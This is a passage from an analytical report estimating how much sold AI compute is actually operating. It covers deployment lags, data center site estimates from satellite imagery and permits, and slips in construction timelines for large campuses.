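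Of 20 million H100e, those shares come to 15.2 million and 11.5 million, slightly less than Epoch AI's 16 million and 12 million. Epoch AI took its figures from the sales totals at the end of earlier quarters, while the formula assumes that the stock grew at the same rate all year. Growth from 16 million to 20 million in one quarter is 25%, which over a full year would multiply the stock by 2.4 rather than 3. Rounding could also explain the gap. If each total is right only to the nearest million, the true share with a one-quarter delay could be from 76% to 85%. Voronoi's figure of 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter would leave 15.5 million running, which is between the formula's 15.2 million and Epoch AI's 16 million.

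An owner whose fleet is growing faster has a smaller share of it running, even with the same lag. Epoch AI estimates that 68% of Meta's chips were operating at the end of 2024 and 74% a year later, with a median lag of one quarter in the 2024 estimate. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Slower growth in Meta's purchases would raise the share by itself, so the increase need not mean that Meta got better at installing servers.

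Growth has been slowing across the industry too. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 factor at roughly 6. These rates are for new sales, but the formula uses the growth rate of the whole stock. The two rates converge if sales keep growing steadily, because the stock is the sum of past sales, but they can differ for years after a surge like the one in 2023.

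| Growth rate | Factor per year | Share operating, one-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, fitted from 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 | 74% | 55% |
| Stock, during 2025 | 3 | 76% | 58% |
| Compute capacity, most recent year | 2.6 | 79% | 62% |
| Quarterly sales, since 2024 | 2.5 | 80% | 63% |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI's January dataset, and the 2.6 comes from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The last row shows what the shares would be if the stock grew at the same rate as sales.

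Starting from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and growing by 2.5 times a year, vendors would have sold another 22 million or so by the end of September 2026, for a total of about 42 million. The 16 million sold by September 2025, multiplied by 2.6, gives the same total. The agreement is reassuring, though both calculations rest on Epoch AI's sales data. With a one-quarter lag, about 33 million would have been running at the end of September 2026, and with a two-quarter lag, about 26 million. The gap between the two cases has grown from 4 million H100e to 7 million in nine months, though slower growth has made it a smaller share of the stock.

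Smooth growth is only an approximation for individual vendors. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with 65% more chips and twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. With a one-quarter lag, none of those 2 million H100-equivalents would have been running when the quarter ended.

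In principle, researchers could turn the formula around and measure the lag. Given an independent count of operating chips, they could divide it by the sales total and solve for L:

L = −ln(operating share) / ln(G)

Small errors in the counts become large errors in the lag. With G = 3, overstating the sales total by 10% adds about one month to L. The 7% gap between Epoch AI's model and Huang's figures corresponds to about 0.8 months. Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for sales are much wider, extending roughly a factor of 1.5 either side of the median. Errors for different chips partly cancel in the total, but the total must be accurate to within a few percent for subtraction to distinguish a two-month lag from a three-month one.

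### When chips wait for different lengths of time

Chips don't all wait equally long before they start running. One server may go straight into a finished hall while another spends a year in a warehouse. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the other third start running almost immediately. It points out that assuming a one-year lag for every chip would then underestimate the number running.

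The size of the error follows from applying the formula to each group and adding the results. With G = 3, all of the quick third is running. Of the slow two thirds, only chips sold more than a year ago are running, and these are a third of that group:

operating share = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or 56%

The median chip in this example waits a year, but applying a one-year lag to every chip gives an estimate of only 33% running. Applying the average wait of eight months gives 48%, which is closer but still too low. A uniform lag gives the correct share only if it is set to 6.4 months, although no chip in the example waits exactly that long.

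Using the average wait underestimates the share of chips running whenever waits vary and the stock is growing. Most chips were sold recently, so a chip that starts work a month earlier than average adds more to today's running stock than one that starts a month later takes away. Using the median can err in either direction. Suppose 90% of chips wait one quarter and the other 10% wait a year because their buildings have no power. The median wait of one quarter gives a running share of 76%, but the true share is 72%. For a stock of 20 million H100e, using the median would overstate operational compute by nearly a million H100e.

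The effect of uneven waiting times on the estimate depends on whether some chips wait a very long time. If half of all chips wait half a quarter and the other half wait two quarters, both within Epoch AI's range, 72% are running. A uniform lag equal to their average wait predicts 71%, a negligible difference. An accurate count of chips stuck for a year would improve the estimate far more than a better measurement of ordinary installations.

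Unequal waits also bias samples of running chips. In Epoch AI's example, chips with no wait are a third of sales but 60% of the chips in operation. Researchers who surveyed working data centers about installation times would wrongly conclude that most chips start running immediately.

### Faulty racks and missing power

Two episodes in 2025 show how the lag can change suddenly. In the first, many companies reportedly had to delay their GB200 systems for months early in the year because the racks, which normally hold 72 GPUs each, had heating problems. In some cases the servers had arrived before the delay. Epoch AI concludes that the ratio of running chips to sold chips was unusually low in the first half of 2025, and says it knows of no comparable problem with the next model, the GB300.

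Nvidia's revenue gives an upper limit on the effect of the faults. Epoch AI's figures imply about $35 billion of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025, nearly 70% of it from Blackwell. At $37,200 per GPU, the Blackwell revenue equals about 660,000 GPUs. Adding the 296,000 sold the quarter before brings Nvidia's Blackwell sales to roughly 2.4 million H100e, about a quarter of all the AI compute that vendors had sold by then. The faults can't have stopped all of these chips, because not every Blackwell chip went into the affected racks and not every rack failed. But a fault in a single product could plausibly have cut the operating share of the world's AI compute by several percentage points.

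A hardware fault lengthens the deployment lag only when it appears after Nvidia has booked the sale. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks by January 2025, and Epoch AI says that heating problems led to the cancellation or delay of some orders. A canceled order never becomes a sale. If Nvidia delivers late, it also books the revenue late, so the lag may not change.

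In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company's main constraint was now a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings that already have power and cooling, rather than a shortage of chips. As a result, he said, Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. This is unusually direct evidence, since it comes from the head of the company that Epoch AI believes to be Nvidia's largest customer. It shows that chips spent time in storage at Microsoft, but Nadella did not say how many or for how long, so it doesn't give a number to put into the formula.

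The two episodes call for different corrections. A heating fault affects one model of chip at many companies, and engineers can fix it within months, so an analyst could account for it by using a longer lag for GB200 sales in early 2025. A power shortage affects whatever chips a particular company is buying and lasts until a building or a grid connection is ready. Correcting for it would require a lag that varies by owner, and companies rarely disclose enough to estimate that.

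### Would a lasting bottleneck show up in chip sales?

Epoch AI gives a reason to think the lag can't have become very long. If companies couldn't install their chips for a long time, they would eventually buy fewer. Strong growth in Nvidia's sales is therefore evidence that there was no severe industry-wide bottleneck in the recent past. Epoch AI accepts that buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure future supply, but argues that this will become irrational or too expensive.

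The argument depends on how long "eventually" is, which a simple calculation can roughly estimate. Suppose sales and installations both start at 4.5 million H100e a quarter. Sales then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, as they have since 2024, but power shortages limit installations to growing by a factor of 2. The surplus chips go into storage. At the GB200 price used above, one H100e of chips costs about $14,700.

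| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per quarter | 11.3 million H100e | 28.1 million H100e |
| Installations per quarter | 9.0 million H100e | 18.0 million H100e |
| Surplus chips in storage | 4.7 million H100e | 30.5 million H100e |
| Time to install the surplus at that pace | 1.6 months | 5.1 months |
| Cost of the surplus chips | $69 billion | $449 billion |

After one year, buyers have $69 billion of chips in storage. This is less than a tenth of what four hyperscalers plan to spend on capex in 2026, and they might well accept it to keep their place in the queue for chips. After two years the surplus costs $449 billion, and it is hard to imagine shareholders tolerating that. Falling chip prices would reduce that cost somewhat. So Epoch AI's argument works against a severe bottleneck that has lasted more than a year or so, but it is much weaker against an extra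 month or two of waiting. An error of that size matters because the plausible range for the delay is only six weeks to six months.

Stockpiling also weakens the argument because it could let a bottleneck raise sales for a time. A company that expects chips to be scarce may order more of them when its buildings fall behind, so that it isn't left with a finished hall and no chips to put in it. Orders also respond slowly. At the fictional campus, the company ordered its chips seven months before the vendor booked the sale, so the vendor's revenue reflected what the company believed about its power supply when it ordered.

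Nvidia's sales after the Microsoft interview fit this account. In the quarter ending in January 2026, its data center revenue was 75% higher than a year earlier. Epoch AI quotes the company as saying that revenue from hyperscalers increased, but more slowly than revenue from other customers. Nvidia did not report Microsoft's purchases separately, so Microsoft may have cut back while others bought more. But total sales gave no sign that one of the largest buyers had chips it couldn't power.

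Slower sales would be just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recognized no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Sales would dip in the same way whether buyers were waiting for Rubin or lacked powered data center space for their Blackwell chips.

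## Estimating a site's compute from satellite images and permits

Measuring the deployment lag requires a count of operating chips that is independent of sales data. The most detailed public attempt is a database from Epoch AI, which covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power by late November 2026. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the equipment outside the buildings and calculates how many chips that power could run.

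### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and finds some by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers. In Mississippi, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and identified the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

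A data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, but you can identify it by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-meter pixels, are enough to date land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. These can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts may have only a few for a given site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its entry for a Google campus in Nebraska, draws on five high-resolution images. If an event happens between two images, analysts can tell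 only that it happened sometime in that interval.

### From cooling units to power

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the power it can supply to them. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The models predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. A formula then gives the IT power:

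IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead exists because cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI normally converts IT power to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

A building at Google's Omaha campus shows how the calculation works, and how easily it can go wrong. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. In Epoch AI's description of its method, the model gives this building 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matches a permit for 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

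144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures agree to within 1%, but the permit covers two buildings. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's draft permit (2025) lists 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2, with 28 cells of 5,160 gallons a minute each. A building with seven of these towers therefore has about 105 MW of cooling.

Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, which implies a cooling overhead of 105 / 79, or 1.33. At that overhead, 210.5 MW of cooling would support 158 MW of IT power, which is the figure Epoch lists for the two buildings together. Most likely, Epoch's description attributes the cooling of both buildings to one, and the database is right.

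The overhead of 1.33 is still puzzling. Epoch AI expects cooling capacity to fall between IT power and facility power, but at a peak PUE of 1.2, each building would have 95 MW of facility power and 105 MW of cooling. Spare equipment could explain the excess cooling. If one of the seven towers were a spare, the other six would provide 90 MW, which is in the expected range. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, lists Building 1 at 87 MW but does not specify which kind of power that is.

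Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. That error was easy to catch, but an estimate 50% too high might have gone unnoticed. The method also fails for Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside.

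### Permits and company statements

Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and sometimes includes blueprints or the number of planned buildings. These documents can be hard to find. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy names the applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC in its public notice for the Omaha permit, so a search for Google's name could miss the notice.

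Companies often install enough backup generators to carry a site's peak load, so adding up their capacity can give an estimate of facility power. Epoch AI warns that some sites, increasingly including the largest ones, have much less backup. At those sites, this method would underestimate facility power.

Permits show what a company may build, but a site can have less or more equipment than its permits cover. For the Goodnight campus in Texas, Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* compared the plans with satellite images from February 2026. Two buildings that were to run on gas turbines were under construction, but the turbines did not appear to have arrived. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI's permits for its Colossus site in Memphis covered 15 temporary turbines, while photographs from an airplane showed 35 in April 2025.

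Company statements can provide information that images and permits don't. Crusoe, for example, published the power capacity of Stargate Abilene and the number of GPUs there. Other statements are less reliable. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from April 3 and found that the builders had not finished the foundations. In its view, the steel was only nearing completion around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

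Where possible, analysts compare several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources for each building's facility power, with figures ranging from 139 MW to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

### From power to chips

If no one has disclosed how many chips a site has, analysts divide its IT power by the IT power each chip needs:

chips = IT power / IT power per chip

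The IT power per chip includes a share of everything around the chip. A GPU in a GB200 system uses up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 for the rest of the server, such as its processors and memory, and by 1.14 for IT equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. The result is about 2,090 watts. For 1 GW of IT power, at 2.53 H100e per GPU:

1,000,000,000 W / 2,090 W = about 478,000 GPUs

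478,000 × 2.53 = about 1.2 million H100e

If the 1 GW were facility power instead, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 714 MW for IT equipment, enough for about 341,000 GPUs or 0.86 million H100e.

Chip counts can also be ambiguous about whether they refer to racks or single GPUs. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a newsletter from a company that sells monitoring of energy sites, lists up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 units" for each Abilene building. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so the literal reading would put 3.6 million GPUs in one building, needing 7.5 GW. Epoch AI finds that such phrases usually refer to single GPUs. If the newsletter means single GPUs, 50,000 of them need about 105 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is about 147 MW of facility power, the same figure Epoch AI chose from its six sources.

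For most sites neither the number of chips nor the model is public. Epoch AI then infers the model from the chips the owner was likely to have at the time. This choice can matter far more than the estimate of power, as the Omaha entry shows:

| Omaha building | Estimated opening | IT power | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
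| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 (expected) | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 (expected) | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The buildings have the same estimated power, so all the growth in compute per building comes from assuming, without observing the chips, that later buildings hold newer ones.

Epoch AI has revised its compute estimates even where the power stayed the same. An earlier version of its *Google Omaha* gave the first two buildings a total of 108,000 H100e, and the current version gives 88,000. In July 2026, Epoch AI expected Google's northern campus at Pryor, Oklahoma, to have 763,000 H100e at 368 MW once its second building opened. After the opening, it listed 637,000 H100e at the same power. Power estimates can also change, and two versions of Epoch AI's *Google Bristow*, about a campus in Virginia, give 279 MW and 238 MW for the same day in May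 2026.

### Telling whether the chips are running

A satellite image can show a finished roof and a full set of cooling towers, but not whether the racks inside are installed, powered or in use. In a chart note about xAI's Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis mentions a lag between a data center being operational and its GPUs being operational. Analysts of satellite images have to infer from indirect signs when the GPUs are operational.

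A spinning fan can leave a smear of colors in a satellite image, because the cameras often record different colors a fraction of a second apart. Water vapor above the cooling towers is another sign that the cooling system is running. At Google's eastern campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, vapor was coming from five of the seven towers at each of two buildings in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* concluded that both buildings were close to full capacity. Vapor is easiest to see in cold air, though, so its absence from a summer image would mean little.

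Parked cars can also help show when a data center opened. At the end of August 2024, the first building at Council Bluffs had all its cooling towers and generators, but construction was continuing and there were almost no cars. By February 2025, construction had stopped and there were many cars. Epoch AI estimated that the building opened in November 2024, about midway between those dates. The true date could be nearly three months earlier or later, which is about as long as the median deployment lag.

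Some of these signs require a judgment about how much activity counts. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counted no operating power at a Meta campus in Alabama, even though a few of the fans on the first building appeared to be spinning in one image. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counted 421 MW of IT power and excluded four more buildings that had roofs and complete structures, because workers were still fitting out the interiors. Including those buildings would have roughly doubled the estimate.

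A working building may also be partly empty, which images of its roof can't show. For a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the expected number of chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development area. Without this adjustment, the estimate would be nearly a third higher.

Drones can get a closer view. In July 2026, Epoch AI expected the second building at Pryor to open around August 24, because three cooling towers were still missing in May. Drone images from September 8 showed spinning fans, and Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* then treated the building as confirmed. The images fit the forecast, but they don't show when the fans started.

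Thermal cameras can detect heat from a data center, but heat alone doesn't prove that its servers are running live AI workloads, because servers also give off heat during testing. SynMax flew a drone over the first two buildings at Abilene, found that all the heat exchangers were warm, and called this "definitive evidence" of such workloads. Yet SynMax expected the next two buildings to show heat during tests before they were handed over. Its images also could not settle the opening date, which Crusoe gave as September 30, 2025, and a research firm cited by SynMax gave as July 31.

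Satellites can also take thermal images. SatVu (2025), a British company, published one of a Texas data center at a resolution of 3.5 meters, showing heat from its cooling systems and substations. According to the space news outlet Payload, such images can show when a site turns on its cooling or when a substation starts to give off heat. That could date a site's first power more precisely than seeing when its roof was finished. However, the data center in SatVu's image was mining bitcoin, and heat alone would not distinguish that from AI work.

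Data on a single site's electricity use, which would seem to be the most direct evidence of its compute, are rarely public. Memphis's utility did announce in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus and would probably get another 150 MW that fall, although these figures left out the site's gas turbines and were closer to a limit on supply than a measurement of use. Data centers typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so an average load of 100 MW would be compatible with 125 MW to 167 MW of capacity.

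### A more cautious use of imagery

The Federation of American Scientists uses much of the same evidence as Epoch AI but does not convert it into an estimate of the number of chips. It follows a building through eight stages, from site clearing, foundations and steel framing to roofing, cooling equipment and final testing, and compares each stage with what the company has announced. It concludes that imagery is better for checking construction than for measuring the compute or activity inside.

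The Federation's report cites a stronger objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are all difficult to determine from images. The Federation responds that analysts can still use images to verify what is visible and to make broad estimates of capacity. It adds that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

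For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 MW to 500 MW, in line with an expected 300 MW. A range that wide would fit almost any plausible figure. The report also isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author had worked on the database. But its caution seems right for measuring the deployment lag. Enough images can date a roof to within weeks, but estimates of the number of chips under it depend mostly on assumptions.

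### Errors and coverage

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 1 GW, that means a range of about 0.71 to 1.4 GW. The cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the values obtained from other evidence, such as known chip counts. This range is narrower, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, so its predictions for new sites may be less accurate.

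When the world's stock of chips triples each year, a factor of 1.4 equals

ln(1.4) / ln(3) = 0.31 years,

or 3.7 months of growth. The error at a single site could therefore hide the whole of a typical deployment lag. A total over many sites should be more accurate, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the errors at 99 equally large sites were independent, the total would usually be right to within 3% or 4%. They are not fully independent, because many of the estimates rely on the same overhead factors, and an error in one of these would shift many sites in the same direction.

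The database also misses many sites. It started with 13 sites in the United States, covering about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026, it covered 44% across 86 sites (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The coverage estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and nearly all opened in 2024 or later. Many data centers below 100 MW are probably missing, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's chips.

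Dividing the compute found at these sites by the coverage would not give a useful world total for this purpose. If the sites had 10 million H100e, for instance, the total could be from 13 million to 33 million. Epoch AI also calculates the coverage from its own chip sales data, so the result would repeat the sales figures.

### The lag built into the estimates

The compute estimates for individual sites have a similar problem. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chip model a site uses, it assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold. For a Google building that starts operating in the first quarter of 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent TPU models, the v6e and v7. If a comparison of these estimates with chip sales showed a lag of one quarter, that lag would come from the assumption and would not be evidence of the actual delay.

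The assumption can also bias the estimated lag. If the true lag were three quarters, a building that opened today would contain chips sold three quarters ago, but the method would assign it the faster chips sold last quarter. The estimate of operating compute would then be too high, and dividing it by total sales would give too short a lag.

Two of Google's buildings may show how sensitive the estimates are to this step. Epoch AI estimates that the third building at Omaha opened on June 30, 2026, with 79 MW and 111,000 H100e. It confirmed on July 7 that the third building at Council Bluffs was operating, also with 79 MW, but estimated its compute at 160,000 H100e. The two entries were last updated a month apart, so a revision of Google's chip mix could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that June 30 and July 7 fall in different quarters, so a one-quarter lag would assign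 the two buildings chips from different quarters of sales.

Epoch AI bases some of its figures for Amazon's chip ownership on its analysis of Amazon's sites, as it does for xAI. It avoids using such figures to infer which chips are at a site. This prevents direct circular reasoning, but the one-quarter assumption remains.

The estimates of power and opening dates from cooling equipment do not use the assumed lag. A better test would combine them with sites where a company has disclosed the chip model and number, which Epoch AI marks separately from its own estimates. Such a site could at least set an upper limit on how long its chips waited, because none can have waited longer than that model had been on sale. Abilene's newer buildings would not qualify. Epoch AI lists 100,800 Nvidia B300 GPUs there in May 2026, but it inferred the model from slightly larger chillers and the rise in B300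 sales at about the same time.

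## How long construction takes and how often announced dates slip

Site records measure the build time, from the start of construction to a stated level of power, better than they measure the deployment lag.

*Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less* (Epoch AI, 2025) covers some of the largest US campuses, including projects by Amazon, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. For each campus, Epoch AI estimated when construction started, when the site first operated and when its facility power would reach 1 GW.

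As of November 2025, the sites that Epoch AI tracked were forecast to reach 1 GW between 1 and 3.6 years after construction began. None had reached it yet. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second campus in Memphis.

Epoch AI's method tends to give early dates. By default, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is complete, which can be too short. It also dates the 1 GW milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have that much power. But gaps in the evidence can make the dates too late, because a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time a new permit or image shows that it has passed 1 GW.

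Build times also leave out everything before construction. Going from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

### Five forecasts and what happened

In November 2025, Epoch AI also forecast when five campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power. Its current site records give IT power, so checking the forecasts means converting between the two. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a default ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 at a hyperscaler's site, where 1 GW of facility power corresponds to 833 MW of IT power, and 1.4 elsewhere, where it corresponds to 714 MW.

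| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Date from current records | Time past the forecast month | Construction start to first operation | Construction start to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 1.7 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 3.5 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 | not reached | – | 30 months | – |
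| Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 13.5 months | 42 months | 63 months (projected) |
| Abilene, Texas | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 (estimated) | 3.1 months | 16 months | 29 months |

All five campuses were later than forecast, which suggests that the forecasts were optimistic and not just imprecise, as one would expect from "earliest point" dates. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene were late by an average of nearly three months, about as long as the median deployment lag. Of the three campuses that have passed 1 GW, only Colossus 2 did so in under two years.

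The scores depend on later estimates by the same organization, some of which are better supported than others. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches its cooling estimates to chip counts in a company filing. The Colossus 2 site had 490 MW of IT power on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15, so it passed 714 MW between those dates. Its true delay could be from five weeks to three and a half months.

The New Carlisle date is less certain because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* infers when buildings 12 to 16 opened, taking the site past 1 GW, from how long earlier buildings took. For Abilene, Oracle said on September 10 that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI estimated November 1 from their appearance in March. The database can also lag behind the site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that Abilene's listed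 power stayed at 421 MW until October 28, seven weeks after Oracle's statement.

The forecast for Fayetteville was off more in capacity than in timing. Epoch AI had called the site "borderline" for 1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, all four buildings have been operational since June 14, with 636 MW of IT power, or about 760 MW of facility power. The usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would still allow for 1 GW. If the original forecast assumed that all four buildings would open in March, construction ran about two and a half months late.

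Prometheus is the largest miss, and a shortage of electricity explains much of it. Meta put many of its servers there in weatherproof tents, which it can build faster than ordinary halls. By the end of August 2026, 12 tents in the north of the campus looked complete, but each group of six was waiting for its own gas power plant. In the south, infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of another six tents. The same video suggested that 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating.

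Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses documents about the power plants to estimate that the other two southern tents and six of the northern ones will open on November 30. The last six northern tents may not open until July 2028, nearly two years after they looked finished, although Epoch AI calls that estimate conservative. Three conventional buildings by another developer should take the campus past 1 GW in July 2027, or in January 2027 if the higher overhead ratio applies to Prometheus.

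Earlier data implied a shorter delay for Prometheus than the current record does. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the site at 680,000 H100e on May 18 and projected 1 million for October 1. The current record lists 419,000 for May 18 and 536,000 for the end of August. At the site's current ratio of compute to power, the June projection would have put Prometheus past 1 GW in October, four months late.

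Much of the slippage seems to happen after the roof is on. At New Carlisle, the roof of building 11 was complete by May 10, 2025, but Epoch AI didn't count the building as operational until December 23, 227 days later. The default assumption is 150 days. For buildings 17 and 18, Epoch AI added four months to that default to account for testing and missing cooling units.

Two other campuses had similar problems. Epoch AI had expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be ready by September 2027. Microsoft announced the opening on April 16, about two weeks late. But Microsoft has since replaced the plan for part of the site with a new nine-building design, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion in May 2028.

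The first phase of Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, has slipped from January 2028 to the end of that year. Three of its buildings already looked complete in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* links their opening to gas turbines that the local utility expects to have running by the end of 2028. Unless Meta finds another source of power, the first buildings will sit unused for more than two years after they are finished.

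### The 2026 dispute over delays

These are a few of the best-known campuses. In 2026, several firms made apparently contradictory claims about how much of the whole industry's planned capacity would be late.

The dispute began in February with a report by Sightline Climate, an energy research firm. According to Latitude Media, Sightline tracked 777 projects larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since January 2024. About 140 of these, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of that was under construction, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported that up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction.

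Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the total to be late, meaning it would slip to 2027 or beyond (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Hiar applies the percentage to projects, but Sightline's own summary, which TMIA reproduces, applies it to capacity. The two shares could differ considerably if the biggest projects are also the most delayed.

Sightline's range of 30% to 50% is lower than its other figures would suggest. Up to 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, had not started construction by February 2026. Sightline put typical build times at 12 to 18 months, so those projects would normally finish in 2027, though it thought some could still open in 2026 if construction sped up dramatically. The summary presents the range as unsurprising given that 26% of expected capacity slipped in 2025. The range is therefore closer to a judgment than to a count of late projects.

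The claim became more dramatic as it spread. TechSpot, for example, reported that 30% to 50% of AI data centers planned for the United States in 2026 would be "delayed or canceled", but Sightline's figures covered the whole world, and it had recorded only nine cancellations.

SynMax reached a similar figure by comparing satellite images with announced schedules. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which draws on a Financial Times report, puts the expected delays at more than three months. One example was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, the builders had cleared six plots, only one of which showed signs of development.

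Oracle and OpenAI said their projects were on schedule, but later evidence favors SynMax at Shackelford. In June, Epoch AI expected the first capacity there on January 1, 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts completion in late 2028. The companies may have been using an internal schedule that differed from the public one, or they may have counted the campus as on time if its first building was on time.

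SynMax's national forecasts are harder to follow. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), published in April, put the likely total for 2026 at about 10 GW. SynMax's later *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* forecast 14–16 GW and called this "the same call we've made consistently since January". SynMax doesn't reconcile the two figures, which may cover different sets of projects.

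In a white paper later in April, researchers at Oxford and Marex, a financial services company, described a "delivery gap" between announced and actual construction and argued that copper and transformer prices reflected announcements instead of likely deliveries. The paper's announcement, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), gives no sample size and no definition of "behind schedule", so its 35-50% range adds little support to Sightline's. Marex funds the research program and employs one of the paper's authors, and its clients trade the commodities in question.

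SemiAnalysis disagreed with all of this in June. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that over six months their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that other companies build and lease out. They also thought Sightline's count of 5 GW under construction was far too low, because the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that for themselves.

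| Source | Sample | What counts as late | Treatment of projects not yet started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, via Hiar | 140 projects worldwide, each above 50 MW | opening in 2027 or later | counted as due in 2026 if the developer said so | 30–50% late |
| SynMax, via Tom's Hardware | US projects due in 2026 | more than three months after the planned date | judged against the announced schedule | 40% at risk |
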